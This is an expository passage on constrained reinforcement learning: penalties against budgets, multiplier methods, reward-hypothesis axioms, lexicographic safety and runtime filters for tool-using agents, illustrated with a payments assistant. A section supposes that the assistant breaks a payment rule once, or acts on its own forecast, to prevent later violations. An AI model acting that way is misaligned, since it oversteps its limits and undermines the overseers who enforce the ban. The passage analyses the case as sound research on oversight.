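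The owner might still prefer the penalty. Under a shared budget, the assistant becomes more careless with unfamiliar suppliers as they become rarer. With a penalty of 50, it verifies every unfamiliar supplier whatever the mix, and the overall rate of violations stays at or below 0.02. People who think a violation does the same damage wherever it happens have a good reason to penalise each one instead of setting a budget for violations.

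### A budget of zero

If the owner allows no violations at all, the tie stops mattering. Any penalty above 20 makes the assistant verify every invoice, which is the only policy that meets the budget, and a penalty of 21,000 has the same effect as one of 21. (The theorem of Paternain and colleagues does not cover this case, because no policy can have fewer than zero violations, so none is strictly inside the limit.)

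In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) work out when this happens in general. They study systems with failure states that the controller must never enter, such as a robot driving along a shelf that must not hit the floor. While the robot is on the shelf, it can always avoid falling, but once it goes over the edge, it will hit the floor whatever it does. The viability kernel is the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure for ever.

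Their main result is that, with any penalty on failure above a certain finite threshold, every optimal policy avoids failure from every state in the kernel and is also the best of the policies that do. A policy that never fails never incurs the penalty, so raising it further lowers the value of unsafe policies without changing the ranking of the safe ones.

The proof assumes bounded rewards, deterministic dynamics and a start inside the viability kernel. It also assumes that the system fails within a fixed number of steps, T, after leaving the kernel. Because the penalty may arrive T steps after the mistake, and discounting shrinks it in the meantime, the sufficient penalty contains a factor of 1/γ^T. With γ = 0.9, this factor is about 8 when T is 20 and 194 when T is 50. Massiani and colleagues therefore suggest penalising the earliest sign that failure has become unavoidable, which for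 the robot means going over the edge rather than hitting the floor.

The size of the penalty needed also depends on the rest of the reward function. In one simulation, a satellite had to avoid crashing or drifting out of radio range. With a reward of 1 for being in the target orbit and nothing elsewhere, any penalty above zero was enough. When the reward instead depended only on being at roughly the right distance, whatever the satellite's speed, the satellite could collect reward on its way to crashing or drifting out of range. The penalty then had to be 111, more than a hundred times the reward for a single step.

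This holds only when the budget is zero. Massiani and colleagues construct a small problem with a permitted risk of 0.01. In this problem, only a penalty of 10 makes the right policy optimal, and that penalty makes every other policy optimal too. They conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks that allow some risk.

Randomness is harder to handle. They expect the result to extend to states from which the controller can avoid failure whatever disturbances occur, but do not prove it. Where no such states exist, they recommend a limit on risk and expect penalties to make behaviour worse. The payments example is already random, and a large penalty does no harm there only because verification is perfect. Suppose instead that a verified payment still has a 1% chance of breaking the rule, and that the assistant may also leave an invoice unpaid for a reward of 0. With a penalty between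 about 21 and 600, the assistant verifies and pays. If an owner who accepts the 1% risk raises the penalty above 600 as a precaution, the assistant stops paying anybody.

The theorem's proof also requires the values of safe and unsafe states to be independent, but in a neural network, an update that lowers the value of unsafe states shifts the values of safe ones too. Massiani and colleagues consider it an open question whether a finite penalty is enough for a policy represented by a network.

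### Multipliers that keep moving

For budgets above zero, one option is to stop looking for a single penalty. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) uses a small monitoring problem to show why this may be necessary. An agent moves between three places, 0, 1 and 2. From place 0 it must go to 1 or 2, and from 1 or 2 it can stay or return to 0. It must spend at least a third of its time in place 1 and at least a third in place 2, and otherwise should be in place 0 as much as possible. The solution is to choose between the two available moves by coin toss every time, so that the agent spends a third of its time in each place.

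We can replace the two requirements with bonuses of λ₁ for each step in place 1 and λ₂ for each step in place 2, against a reward of 1 for each step in place 0. (A bonus for time spent is equivalent to a penalty for time missed.) If both bonuses are below 1, the agent returns to place 0 whenever it can. This takes up half its time, so an even split of the rest gives places 1 and 2 a quarter each. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the agent goes to place 1 and stays there. If both bonuses equal 1, every policy earns the same.

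Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observe that constrained reinforcement learning can therefore solve problems that no fixed weighting of rewards can. They also observe that methods that adjust the multipliers during training do not, in general, settle on an optimal policy, since each policy these methods produce is the best response to some set of weights. The researchers expect such cases to be common because a CMDP often needs a random policy, which an ordinary MDP never does. With the correct multipliers, a random and a non-random policy must then both be optimal for the penalised problem.

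Their remedy is to make the multipliers part of the state. During training, the agent learns what to do for every combination of weights it might face. After training, the software keeps updating the weights as the agent works:

new λ = max( 0, old λ + η × [ observed cost − limit ] )

where η is a step size. (They write it for requirements of the "at least" kind, with the sign reversed.) The agent then switches between policies, none of which is right by itself. Under conditions much like those for the zero duality gap, plus unbiased measurement of the costs, the long-run average meets every limit with probability one, and the average reward is within an amount proportional to η of the best possible.

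In the three-place problem, the agent's probability of staying in place 1 jumped between 0 and 1, but over the whole run it spent a third of its time there. In a larger version, the agent had to watch four regions for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the time, and it met all four requirements in all 100 test runs.

Suppose the payments assistant's penalty starts at zero and changes once a month, after 100 invoices, with η = 30, and that violations occur exactly as often as expected. A month of paying everything at once raises the penalty by 30 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 4.5, and a month of verifying lowers it by 1.5. The assistant pays everything at once for the first five months, which brings the penalty to 22.5. It soon settles into a cycle of three months of verifying and one of paying at once. The long-run average is five violations a month, as the budget requires, but each cycle has twenty violations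 in one month and none in the other three. The running total stays 65 to 80 violations over budget indefinitely, because the excess from the opening months is never made up. An owner who knew to start the penalty near 20 would avoid most of this excess.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that the moving multiplier is a record of how far the agent has fallen behind. It serves the same purpose as the counter that could replace the assistant's coin toss, and it too must keep running after training ends.

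### Getting one usable policy

The usual theory is of little help to developers who want to stop training and deploy what they have, because its guarantee covers a mixture, in which the system stores every policy from training and picks one at random to follow. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that storing every policy takes a lot of memory and that the one picked may break the limit badly. In practice, people deploy the last policy and give up the guarantee.

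Lu and colleagues prove a guarantee for the last policy itself. They use the augmented Lagrangian, an old tool from optimisation, which adds a quadratic term with a weight β:

L_β(π, λ) = J(π) − (β/2) { max[ 0, J_C(π) − d + λ/β ]² − (λ/β)² }

For the payments assistant with λ = 20 and β = 100, always paying at once now scores 5.875, always verifying scores 6.875, and paying a quarter of invoices at once scores 7.0. This removes the tie, so only the right policy has the highest score.

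This does not contradict Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, because the quadratic term does not set a fixed penalty per violation. It depends on how often the policy breaks the rule overall, so the penalty for one bad payment changes with the rate of the others. Lu and colleagues note that this rules out some standard reinforcement learning tools, which assume that the reward function stays the same as the policy changes. It also makes the guarantee computationally demanding. The number of gradient calculations grows as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the permitted error in both the reward and the limit, so halving ε requires 64 times as many. The proofs cover problems with finitely many states and a simple family of policies that are linear in hand-chosen features. The evidence for neural networks is only experimental. In those experiments, the method performed about as well as PPO-Lagrangian and Constrained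 Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm that builds the limit into each update.

A simpler penalty on the overall rate can break the tie too. Charge the assistant only for the excess over its budget, so that it maximises

6 + 4p − w × max( 0, 0.2p − 0.05 )

With w = 30, the score rises until p = 0.25 and then falls. Any weight above 20 gives the same answer, just as any penalty above 20 did for a budget of zero. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) state a similar theorem for their method IP3O, where the multiplier is the threshold for the weight. IP3O also gives a small incentive for staying inside the limit, to make training more stable. In the payments example, this incentive would keep the assistant somewhat below its budget at any weight above 20.

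The useful distinction is therefore between a penalty on each violation and a penalty on exceeding the budget. To penalise exceeding the budget, the designer must first state the budget, which is a constraint that the penalty then enforces.

### When a coin toss is not available

The zero duality gap relies on randomness, which lets an agent average a cautious policy with a bold one. Ramirez and colleagues give an example where there is nothing to average. The task is to choose a number x between 0 and π/2 that makes cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below some level, say 0.5. The answer is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87.

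With a penalty, the task is to minimise cos x + c sin x. For any c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. For any c above 1, it is at x = 0, where sin x is 0, which meets the limit, but cos x takes its worst possible value. At c = 1, both endpoints are minima, but the correct answer is not. In the payments assistant example, the correct penalty at least made the correct policy one of the optimal ones.

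Tossing a coin to choose between x = 0 and x = π/2 would change this, because sin x would then average 0.5, which meets the limit, and cos x would also average 0.5, which beats 0.87. This works for an agent whose limit applies to an average, but not for a developer who must fit one neural network into the memory of a phone, because a network that is too large still won't fit if it alternates with a smaller one. The zero duality gap of a CMDP likewise depends on the constraint bounding an average, which lets good and bad outcomes offset each other, so it doesn't help an owner who wants a limit on every single case.

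Changing the multiplier during training is not enough by itself to solve the cosine problem either. Ramirez and colleagues report that the plain method fails to converge on it. When they added damping, so that the multiplier responded to the trend in violations as well as their current level, the method reached the correct answer at every limit they tested.

The duality gap can also be nonzero when nobody knows exactly how the environment behaves. In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) seek a policy that meets its limit and earns as much reward as possible in the worst case over a range of models. Their counterexample has two states. The agent earns reward in the home state and has to earn a minimum amount of a second quantity in the other state. At home, it can choose to stay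 or take an action that moves it to the other state with an unknown probability between 25% and 75%.

The worst case is 75% for the reward, since the agent then spends the least time at home, and 25% for the requirement. The two calculations therefore assume different environments and no longer share a single occupancy measure, so the argument from occupancy measures fails. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a requirement of 0.1, the formulas give a best worst-case reward of 1.727, while the lowest bound from any multiplier is 1.755.

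The gap is under 2%, but a more serious consequence is that, as in the cosine problem, a fixed weight leads the agent to take the uncertain action always or never, when the best policy takes it about 42% of the time. In this example, tossing a coin once at the start to choose between always and never would close the gap. Ma and colleagues mention an earlier proof that the gap is zero, which changes the set of policies considered. They also say that multiplier methods may still succeed when there is a gap. Their own algorithm uses no multipliers and improves the policy on whichever requirement it currently fails, but the algorithm's error grows with the range of models it has to allow for. In a grid world where the floor was slippery in testing but not in training, their algorithm took the longer, safer path, while the ordinary constrained method took the short one.

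### What a penalty weight does not reveal

Ramirez and colleagues also complain more broadly that penalty weights are hard to choose in practice. A weight has no meaning by itself because the terms it balances are in different units, and a value that suits one task is little help in choosing one for the next. Developers therefore find it by trial and error, with a full training run for each trial. In one of their examples, a network had to have at least half of its parameters set to zero. A systematic search over penalty weights took seven training runs to get within one percentage point of the target, whereas a method with an adjustable multiplier can get that close in one run.

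In one experiment, researchers required a classifier to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one of two classes. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average within a percentage point of 70%. The 14 smallest left it near 50%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 reached the target, with an accuracy of 84%, compared with 74% for the penalty that came closest to the target. The researchers concede that a finer search might well have found a penalty that worked, but they argue that the step size is much easier to get right. A poor step size only makes the solution worse, while a poor penalty weight changes the problem being solved.

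Accountability may be the strongest reason for an overseer to prefer constraints, and it would still apply even if penalties always found the right policy. An auditor can check whether a system meets a stated limit, and if a company relaxes that limit from 1% to 2%, anyone can see the change. Lowering a penalty weight from 50 to 30 may have the same effect, but it looks like routine tuning and doesn't make any written figure false. Ramirez and colleagues imagine a classifier that is supposed to treat two groups equally. Its developers accept a small difference in exchange for accuracy, then report only the accuracy.

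They accept that penalties suit matters of degree, and that a project may reasonably keep its penalty if a little tuning gives acceptable results, unless the requirement is non-negotiable. Their claim also excludes classical methods that penalise only the excess over a limit. They admit that multiplier methods can oscillate or diverge, and that damping them adds more settings to tune. However, a multiplier that grows without end often means that no policy can meet the limit, and a fixed penalty doesn't give that warning.

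### The case for penalties

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, take the opposite side. They start from the reward hypothesis, that a single number can express any goal, and argue that a designer who finds it hard to write a reward function will find it no easier to write a cost function and a limit as well. They would rather calculate the penalty. For tasks that end on reaching a goal or an unsafe state, their "Minmax penalty" sets the reward for an unsafe ending at

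min { R_min , (R_min − R_max) × D / C }

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards in the task. D is the longest average time that any policy takes to finish. C is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of ending safely, and it measures how much control the agent has. When C is small, the agent's choices barely affect its safety, so the penalty has to be large to influence those choices.

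If we treat one invoice as a whole task for the payments assistant, with rewards of 6 and 10, D equal to one step and C equal to 0.2, the formula gives a reward of −20 for a payment that breaks the rule. A reward just below −10 would be enough (10 minus a penalty slightly above 20), so the formula is more cautious than necessary here. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that with any reward below the formula's value, every optimal policy minimises the chance of an unsafe ending. Unlike the theorem of Massiani and colleagues, their result covers random environments, including those where some risk is unavoidable. But such a reward always leads to the lowest achievable risk, so it cannot express an owner's willingness to accept a 1% risk in exchange for getting the invoices paid.

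Nobody can calculate C and D for a realistic task, so the agent instead uses the difference between the highest and lowest values it has learned so far. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested this on a navigation task from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot environments that OpenAI released in 2019, in a version that ended the episode at the first collision. An agent with the learned penalty failed far less often, but also earned less reward, than CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, a multiplier method, both with a cost limit of zero. The test favours penalties, because a collision that ends the task and a cost limit of zero are the conditions under which they should work in theory. The researchers acknowledge that the method does not yet handle unsafe states that the agent can pass through, or accidents that differ in severity. They also found that penalties much larger than necessary slow learning down,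 an effect that theorems about optimal policies do not cover.

The original Safety Gym benchmark is well-known evidence for penalties. Massiani and colleagues cite it as showing that penalty methods found useful policies within the limits and outperformed CPO, which was designed for constraints. Nangue Tasse and colleagues, however, describe the same benchmark as showing that CPO accumulated less cost than TRPO-Lagrangian. The two accounts may be based on different measures. The methods the benchmark introduced, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, adjust the penalty to meet a stated limit. If these are the penalty methods that did well, the result favours one way of enforcing a constraint over another and doesn't support using a fixed penalty.

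Newer comparisons have not produced a consistent winner. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots to navigate without a map. Most methods use a signal of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, so the agent must crash many times to learn what is dangerous. Their penalty instead measures how often the policy would choose the same unsafe action in similar situations, which the software can check without more crashes. They report fewer collisions than both a constrained algorithm and algorithms that penalise the ordinary collision signal. Since the ordinary penalty also led to more collisions, the gain seems to come from better information, not from using a penalty. They add that it is unclear how to give guarantees for any of these methods, including constrained ones, when they use neural networks.

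Hazra and colleagues likewise report a better balance of safety and reward for IP3O than for earlier methods, including CPO, PPO with a multiplier and two other penalty methods. The augmented Lagrangian method of Lu and colleagues has more theory behind it but only matched PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. All these experiments compare policies that training happened to find, which depend on tuning and on how informative the cost signal is. The results are a fair guide to which algorithm to try first, but they don't show whether the trained policy will stay within its budget. To check that, somebody still has to state the budget and count the violations.

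## Whether a constraint can be written as a preference

No fixed penalty per violation reliably keeps the payments assistant to a budget above zero. But a penalty is only the simplest way to put a rule into a reward function, and a better-designed reward might work. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, put forward in 2004, holds that any goal can be expressed as a single reward, which implies that such a reward exists. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out the conditions under which the hypothesis is true.

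### Five axioms

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking. A history is a finite sequence of observations and actions, and the ranking compares probability distributions over histories, so it covers gambles as well as certainties. Some reward function reproduces the ranking exactly when it satisfies five axioms:

- Completeness: of any two distributions, one is better or they are equally good.
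- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when this still holds after mixing each of them, in the same proportion, with any C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

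The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern introduced the first four in the 1940s as conditions for rational choice. These four are enough to give every complete history a number, its utility, so that a better gamble always has a higher expected utility. The fifth makes it possible to divide that number into rewards for single steps:

u(step, then history) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(history)

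Bowling and colleagues have also formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, give a simple argument for independence. Suppose a person chooses between A and B, but a coin toss decides whether they receive their choice or C. Imagine that somebody has already tossed the coin and hidden the result. If it landed heads, the person receives C whatever they chose. If it landed tails, they receive their choice, just as they would without a coin. The person therefore has no reason to choose differently because of the coin.

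Continuity means that any outcome, however bad, is worth risking for any gain if its probability is low enough. Someone who prefers ten dollars to one dollar, and one dollar to death, must be willing to accept some tiny risk of death to get ten dollars instead of one.

The fifth axiom excludes some ordinary rules. Suppose the assistant must order paper exactly once, on Monday or on Tuesday, and the state does not record what it did on Monday. Let b be the amount that ordering on Tuesday adds to the total reward. Then b must be negative for ordering on Monday alone to beat ordering on both days, but positive for ordering on Tuesday alone to beat never ordering, so no reward works unless the state includes Monday's order. Two limits, at least one order and at most one, would express the rule without the extra memory. Miura (2023) proves more generally, in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional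 Markov Reward*, that several rewards together can characterise any set of acceptable deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases.

### How a budget breaks independence and continuity

A limit on an average conflicts with the axioms, and extra memory does not remove the conflict. In an example by Bowling and colleagues, an agent makes two moves, each left (L) or right (R). It should maximize its average reward while keeping the average of a second score at zero or above.

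| History | Reward | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

A coin toss between RL and RR, called A, earns 0.5 on average and its second score averages 0, so it meets the limit. LL earns 1 but scores −1, which breaks the limit, so A ranks above LL. If each is mixed half and half with RR, the mixture with A earns 0.25 and scores 0.5, while the mixture with LL earns 0.5 and scores 0. Both mixtures meet the limit and the one with LL earns more, so the preference reverses, which violates independence.

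For continuity, let B be a coin toss between LR and RR, which meets the limit and earns nothing. It ranks below A and above LL. Any mixture of A and LL with even the slightest chance of LL has an average score below zero, so it ranks below B. With no chance of LL, the mixture is simply A and ranks above B. No mixture is exactly as good as B. (The version printed in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* uses RR where this one uses LL, and mistakenly treats RR as breaking the limit, but the conclusion is right.)

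The payments assistant shows the same reversal. With a budget of 0.05 violations per invoice, its owner ranks always verifying above always paying at once. Suppose a random draw makes the assistant verify three invoices in four, and the owner decides only how it handles the rest. The owner will want it to pay those at once, because this earns 7 per invoice instead of 6 and stays within the budget.

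No reward can express this ranking. The assistant pays at once with probability p, and its expected reward is linear in p whatever rewards a designer assigns to its two actions. The owner, however, ranks policies higher as p rises to 0.25 and much lower beyond that. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove more generally, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, that if any single reward reproduces a ranking built from several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards does too. For a reward and a cost, a weighted sum amounts to a fixed penalty, so if no fixed penalty reproduces the ranking, no other reward over the same states and actions can. The exceptions are degenerate cases, such as a limit that every policy meets.

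### Whether to blame the budget or the axioms

One response is to blame the budget. Before the random draw, the owner's best plan is to pay at once whenever the draw permits it. After the draw has permitted it, paying at once causes 0.2 violations per invoice, so an owner who applies the budget again at that point will forbid it. The owner now rejects the plan despite having learned nothing that it did not already allow for. An average limit makes the right action in one situation depend on situations that did not occur. This is also why the assistant became more careless with unfamiliar suppliers as they became rarer. Bowling and colleagues observe that constrained problems do not always fit their notion of goals and purposes, and they do not weaken the axioms to accommodate these problems.

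In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that anyone who writes a reward function forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and should ask whether that is appropriate. Completeness excludes values that people may be unable to compare, such as happiness and justice. Independence excludes the kind of risk sensitivity found in the Allais paradox. Many people would take a certain million dollars over a gamble that offers a chance of five million but also a 1% chance of nothing. When both options will probably pay nothing, many of the same people choose the larger prize, even though the second choice changes only a part that both options share. Whether this is a mistake has been disputed since 1953.

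A budget also need not describe anyone's values. A company and its auditor might agree on at most 50 bad payments per 1,000 because both can check the count, without believing that the 51st is far worse than the 50th. The axioms are about one person's ranking of outcomes, and an agreement between two parties can be sensible without being such a ranking. The argument from the hidden coin is therefore strong when a budget is supposed to express how bad violations are, but much weaker when the budget is a tool for holding someone to account.

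Some constraints cannot be expressed as a ranking of histories, so the question of whether they satisfy the axioms does not arise. Skalse and Abate discuss the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state. Two agents could have the same history even though only one of them was always able to return. A ranking of histories must treat the two agents alike, although only one followed the instruction.

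A ban on all violations can break independence, just as a budget can. Suppose two policies never violate the rule, one earning 6 and the other 5, and each is mixed with the same chance of a violation. If the ban simply rejects every policy that carries any risk of violation, both mixtures fail equally and the preference for 6 over 5 is lost. To keep independence, the ranking must still compare policies that fail the ban.

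### Ranking safety above reward

In 1954, the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that if a ranking satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, but perhaps not continuity, the utility of an outcome is a list of numbers. Two lists are ordered like words in a dictionary, by the first entry where they differ. Such a ranking is called lexicographic.

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) extend Hausner's theorem to Markov decision processes. Under their "Safety First" axiom, some outcome is so bad that any gamble with a chance of it, however small, ranks below every gamble with no chance of it. Continuity still holds among safe outcomes. The utility then has two parts, the first for safety and the second for ordinary utility. A safe outcome with ordinary utility u gets (0, u), and the unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0). The expected value of the first part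 is therefore minus the probability of the unsafe outcome.

If breaking the payment rule is the unsafe outcome, paying one invoice immediately has a utility of (−0.2, 8), because 80% of such payments are safe and earn 10. Verifying has a utility of (0, 6). Verifying is preferred because it is safer, and the 8 and the 6 are never compared.

Over a sequence of steps, the utility builds up backwards. If everything after a safe step has utility (u₁, u₂), and the step itself earns r, the whole sequence has

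( u₁, (1 + u₁)r + γu₂ )

Since 1 + u₁ is the probability that the rest of the sequence is safe, a reward of 10 counts as 9 when there is a 10% chance of an unsafe event later.

A lexicographic agent never needs to randomize, though an agent with a violation budget may. Choosing at random between two actions gives an average of their lists, which can never rank above the better list. Independence also means that how often other situations arise doesn't affect the choice in this one. The assistant would treat an unfamiliar supplier the same way whether such suppliers sent half of all invoices or a fifth. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a lexicographic agent has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state, as in an ordinary MDP. They say CMDPs differ because they break both independence and continuity, while a lexicographic ranking breaks only continuity.

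The proof assumes that every part of the utility is discounted. Safety First does not discount the safety part, so the theorem does not strictly cover it. For a task with a fixed number of steps, reasoning backwards from the last step also leads to the theorem's conclusion, if the policy can depend on how many steps remain.

Deterministic policies are easier to justify to an auditor, but they can be hard to find in a CMDP. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), the reinforcement learning researcher Csaba Szepesvári explains that even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard.

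### One chance in a billion

Suppose a verified payment still has a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking the rule, and the assistant can avoid this risk by leaving the invoice unpaid, which earns nothing. Under Safety First, it leaves every invoice unpaid, and it would do the same if each verified payment earned 6 million instead of 6. With a reward of 6, an assistant with a finite penalty for violations would stop paying only if that penalty exceeded 6 billion.

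No finite penalty reproduces the lexicographic ranking in general, because under any penalty some differences in risk are too small to outweigh a difference in reward. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can express such a ranking only in degenerate cases, such as when the two objectives always agree or always conflict. A finite penalty can still enforce zero violations, since that only requires the best policy to rank first, regardless of how the others are ordered.

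Having to estimate the risks from data makes the problem worse. Showing with 95% confidence that a risk is below one in a billion takes about three billion trials without a single violation. With any realistic amount of data, the estimated risks of two policies will differ by far more than one in a billion through chance alone, so they will rarely be exactly equal. The reward will therefore rarely affect which policy the agent prefers, and that preference will often depend on noise.

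Shakerinava and colleagues cite earlier work that allows some slack in each objective, so that the agent can ignore small differences in risk. Two ways of defining this slack both cause problems. If the agent treats any two risks within one in a million of each other as equal, its preferences are not transitive, because it considers a risk of zero equal to 0.8 in a million, and 0.8 equal to 1.6, but zero better than 1.6. If it instead accepts any risk within one in a million of the lowest achievable risk, it has a violation budget again, along with the failure of independence and the need for randomness.

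Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that their approach suits only objectives that nobody would trade off, which may be uncommon in practice. One possible use they suggest is keeping an AI system inside a sandbox, an isolated test environment. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 other ways of stating goals and argue that none is both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise.

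### A reward that fits any fixed policy

A simple way to turn any rule into a reward is to choose a deterministic policy that obeys the rule, then give the agent +1 whenever it does what that policy would do and −1 otherwise. Following the policy earns +1 at every step, which is the maximum, and each departure lowers the total by 2 before discounting. The policy is therefore the only optimal one, apart from what it would do in states it never reaches. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves this with rewards of 0 and −1.

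The construction shows that we cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an agent is obeying a constraint or maximising a reward. For the same reason, it is a poor argument that constraints are "really" objectives. It works equally well for a policy that breaks every rule, so it does not depend on anything specific to constraints.

The construction also requires the designer to know the right policy beforehand, whereas solving a constrained problem is a way to find it. If the risk of paying at once fell from 20% to 2%, a budget of 0.05 would let the assistant pay every invoice at once, but the +1 and −1 would still reward the old policy. The construction also fails for the policy that pays a quarter of invoices at once, chosen at random. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* assigns a reward of 0 to every action that the policy sometimes takes. Here that includes both actions, so every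 policy gets the same total reward.

Training seldom finds the exact optimum, so Skalse and Abate think a reward should rank all policies correctly. Rewards of +1 and −1 fail badly by this standard, because the assistant loses as much reward for verifying an invoice unnecessarily as for making a forbidden payment.

Abel and Ho (2026) emphasise in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that goals also have to combine with other goals. Suppose one such reward encodes a policy that obeys a spending rule, and another encodes a policy that obeys a privacy rule. In some situation the first policy takes action X, which breaks the privacy rule, and the second takes action Y, which breaks the spending rule. A third action, Z, would obey both rules. If the designer adds the two rewards together, X and Y each score 0 and Z scores −2, whereas banning violations of either rule would leave Z as the only choice.

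### Breaking a rule once to prevent five violations

All of these rankings leave open whose violations count. Suppose five other payment assistants at the company are each about to pay an unapproved supplier. Our assistant can stop them only by making one unapproved payment itself, which will trigger a fraud alert and freeze the accounts.

The philosopher Robert Nozick discussed cases with this structure in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He distinguished a goal of minimising violations of rights from what he called side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal. Someone with the goal may violate one person's right to prevent five similar violations by others, but a side constraint forbids this. Nozick recognised that it can look irrational to care about violations and yet refuse to reduce them. He drew on Kant's principle that people are ends and not merely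 means to defend side constraints. He left open whether a side constraint may give way to avert a catastrophe.

The formalisms give different results for the payments case. The table covers a version of the case in which the five payments are certain unless the assistant acts, all six payments would happen at about the same time, and the assistant gains nothing else by paying.

| Formalism | What the assistant does |
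|---|---|
| Penalty for every violation in the company | Pays, for one penalty instead of five |
| Penalty only for its own violations | Refuses |
| Limit of two expected violations in the company | Pays, because refusing leads to five |
| Limit of zero violations in the company | Has no policy that meets the limit |
| Lexicographic ranking, fewest violations in the company first | Pays |
| Safety First, with any violation in the company as the unsafe event | Is indifferent, because both choices have a safety part of −1 |
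| Ban on unapproved payments by the assistant | Refuses |

Small changes to the case alter some of these answers. With a discount factor of 0.9, five violations that are 16 steps away count as 0.93 of a violation now, so an assistant that minimises discounted violations refuses. Safety First ranks one violation the same as five because an unsafe event ends the sequence. An assistant that follows it therefore prefers a 90% chance of five violations to the certainty of one, if the other assistants are only 90% likely to make their payments.

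The table also shows that a reward can lead to the same verdict as a side constraint if it penalises only what the assistant itself does. Nozick considered giving infinite negative weight to one's own violations in a footnote, but dismissed such devices as gimmicks. Such a penalty is quite natural in the framework of Bowling and colleagues, because a history includes the agent's own actions and a ranking of histories can treat them differently from other people's.

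A difference remains when the five violations would be the assistant's own. The dilemma doesn't arise while a ban is in force, because the ban blocks those payments too. It can arise if the assistant expects somebody to switch off the ban next week and give it instructions that lead to five bad payments. An assistant that minimises its own violations would then make one bad payment now to prevent them, whereas a ban on each action forbids today's payment regardless of what will happen next week.

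Kant's principle hardly applies to a list of approved suppliers, but an overseer has a practical reason to prefer the ban. The exception depends on the agent's prediction that five violations will follow, and that prediction may be wrong or based on planted evidence. The overseer can enforce the ban by checking only the payment.

Anthropic gives a similar reason for placing a few "hard constraints" on Claude: bright lines can make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable. It accepts that such rules can work badly in situations that nobody foresaw. One of the hard constraints is that Claude should never provide significant help with a bioweapons attack. As worded, this is a side constraint, because it rules out helping one attacker in order to catch five others, even if that might reduce the total number of attacks.

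## Filters that block actions at run time

An overseer can enforce a ban on single actions by checking each one before it takes effect, but some rules cannot be enforced this way. A filter can block payments to unapproved suppliers, but it cannot guarantee that every approved supplier eventually gets paid, even though both rules are equally clear. Computer scientists have worked out which rules filters can enforce on ordinary programs, and most of their results also apply to agents that use tools.

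### Safety and liveness

Runtime verification checks a record of a program's actions against a formal rule, during the run or after it. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through MonPoly, an existing checking program. One of their rules required an approval before any destructive action. One run passed because the agent obtained confirmation before deleting a database record. This kind of checker is a monitor, so it does not block actions. Runtime enforcement is a filter because it runs the same check before each action and uses the result to determine whether the action takes effect.

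The theory treats a run as a sequence of actions that may go on for ever, and a rule as the set P of acceptable runs. P is a safety property if every unacceptable run x goes wrong at some definite point:

x ∉ P ⇒ there is an n such that no continuation of x₁ x₂ … xₙ is in P

A rule against paying unapproved suppliers is a safety property because once an assistant breaks it, nothing it does later makes the run acceptable. Spending caps are safety properties too, as are many rules about order, such as sending no more messages after the user withdraws permission.

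P is a liveness property if no finite sequence of actions is ever beyond repair:

for every finite sequence u, some continuation of u is in P

"Every approved invoice eventually gets paid" is a liveness property because, however long an invoice has been waiting, the assistant might still pay it tomorrow. Every rule about individual runs combines a safety property with a liveness property, and most real instructions contain some of each.

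### Which rules a filter can enforce

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analysed what he called execution monitors. These observe the steps of a running program and halt it when the next step would break a rule. (Despite the name, they are filters, because they stop things.) They have no information about future steps, or about what the program would have done in other circumstances, and this limits them in three ways:

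- An execution monitor judges one run at a time, so the rule must sort runs into good and bad individually.
- The program may stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let an unacceptable partial run continue in the hope that a later step will repair it.
- If the monitor rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps.

Any rule that fits all three is a safety property, so execution monitors can enforce nothing else.

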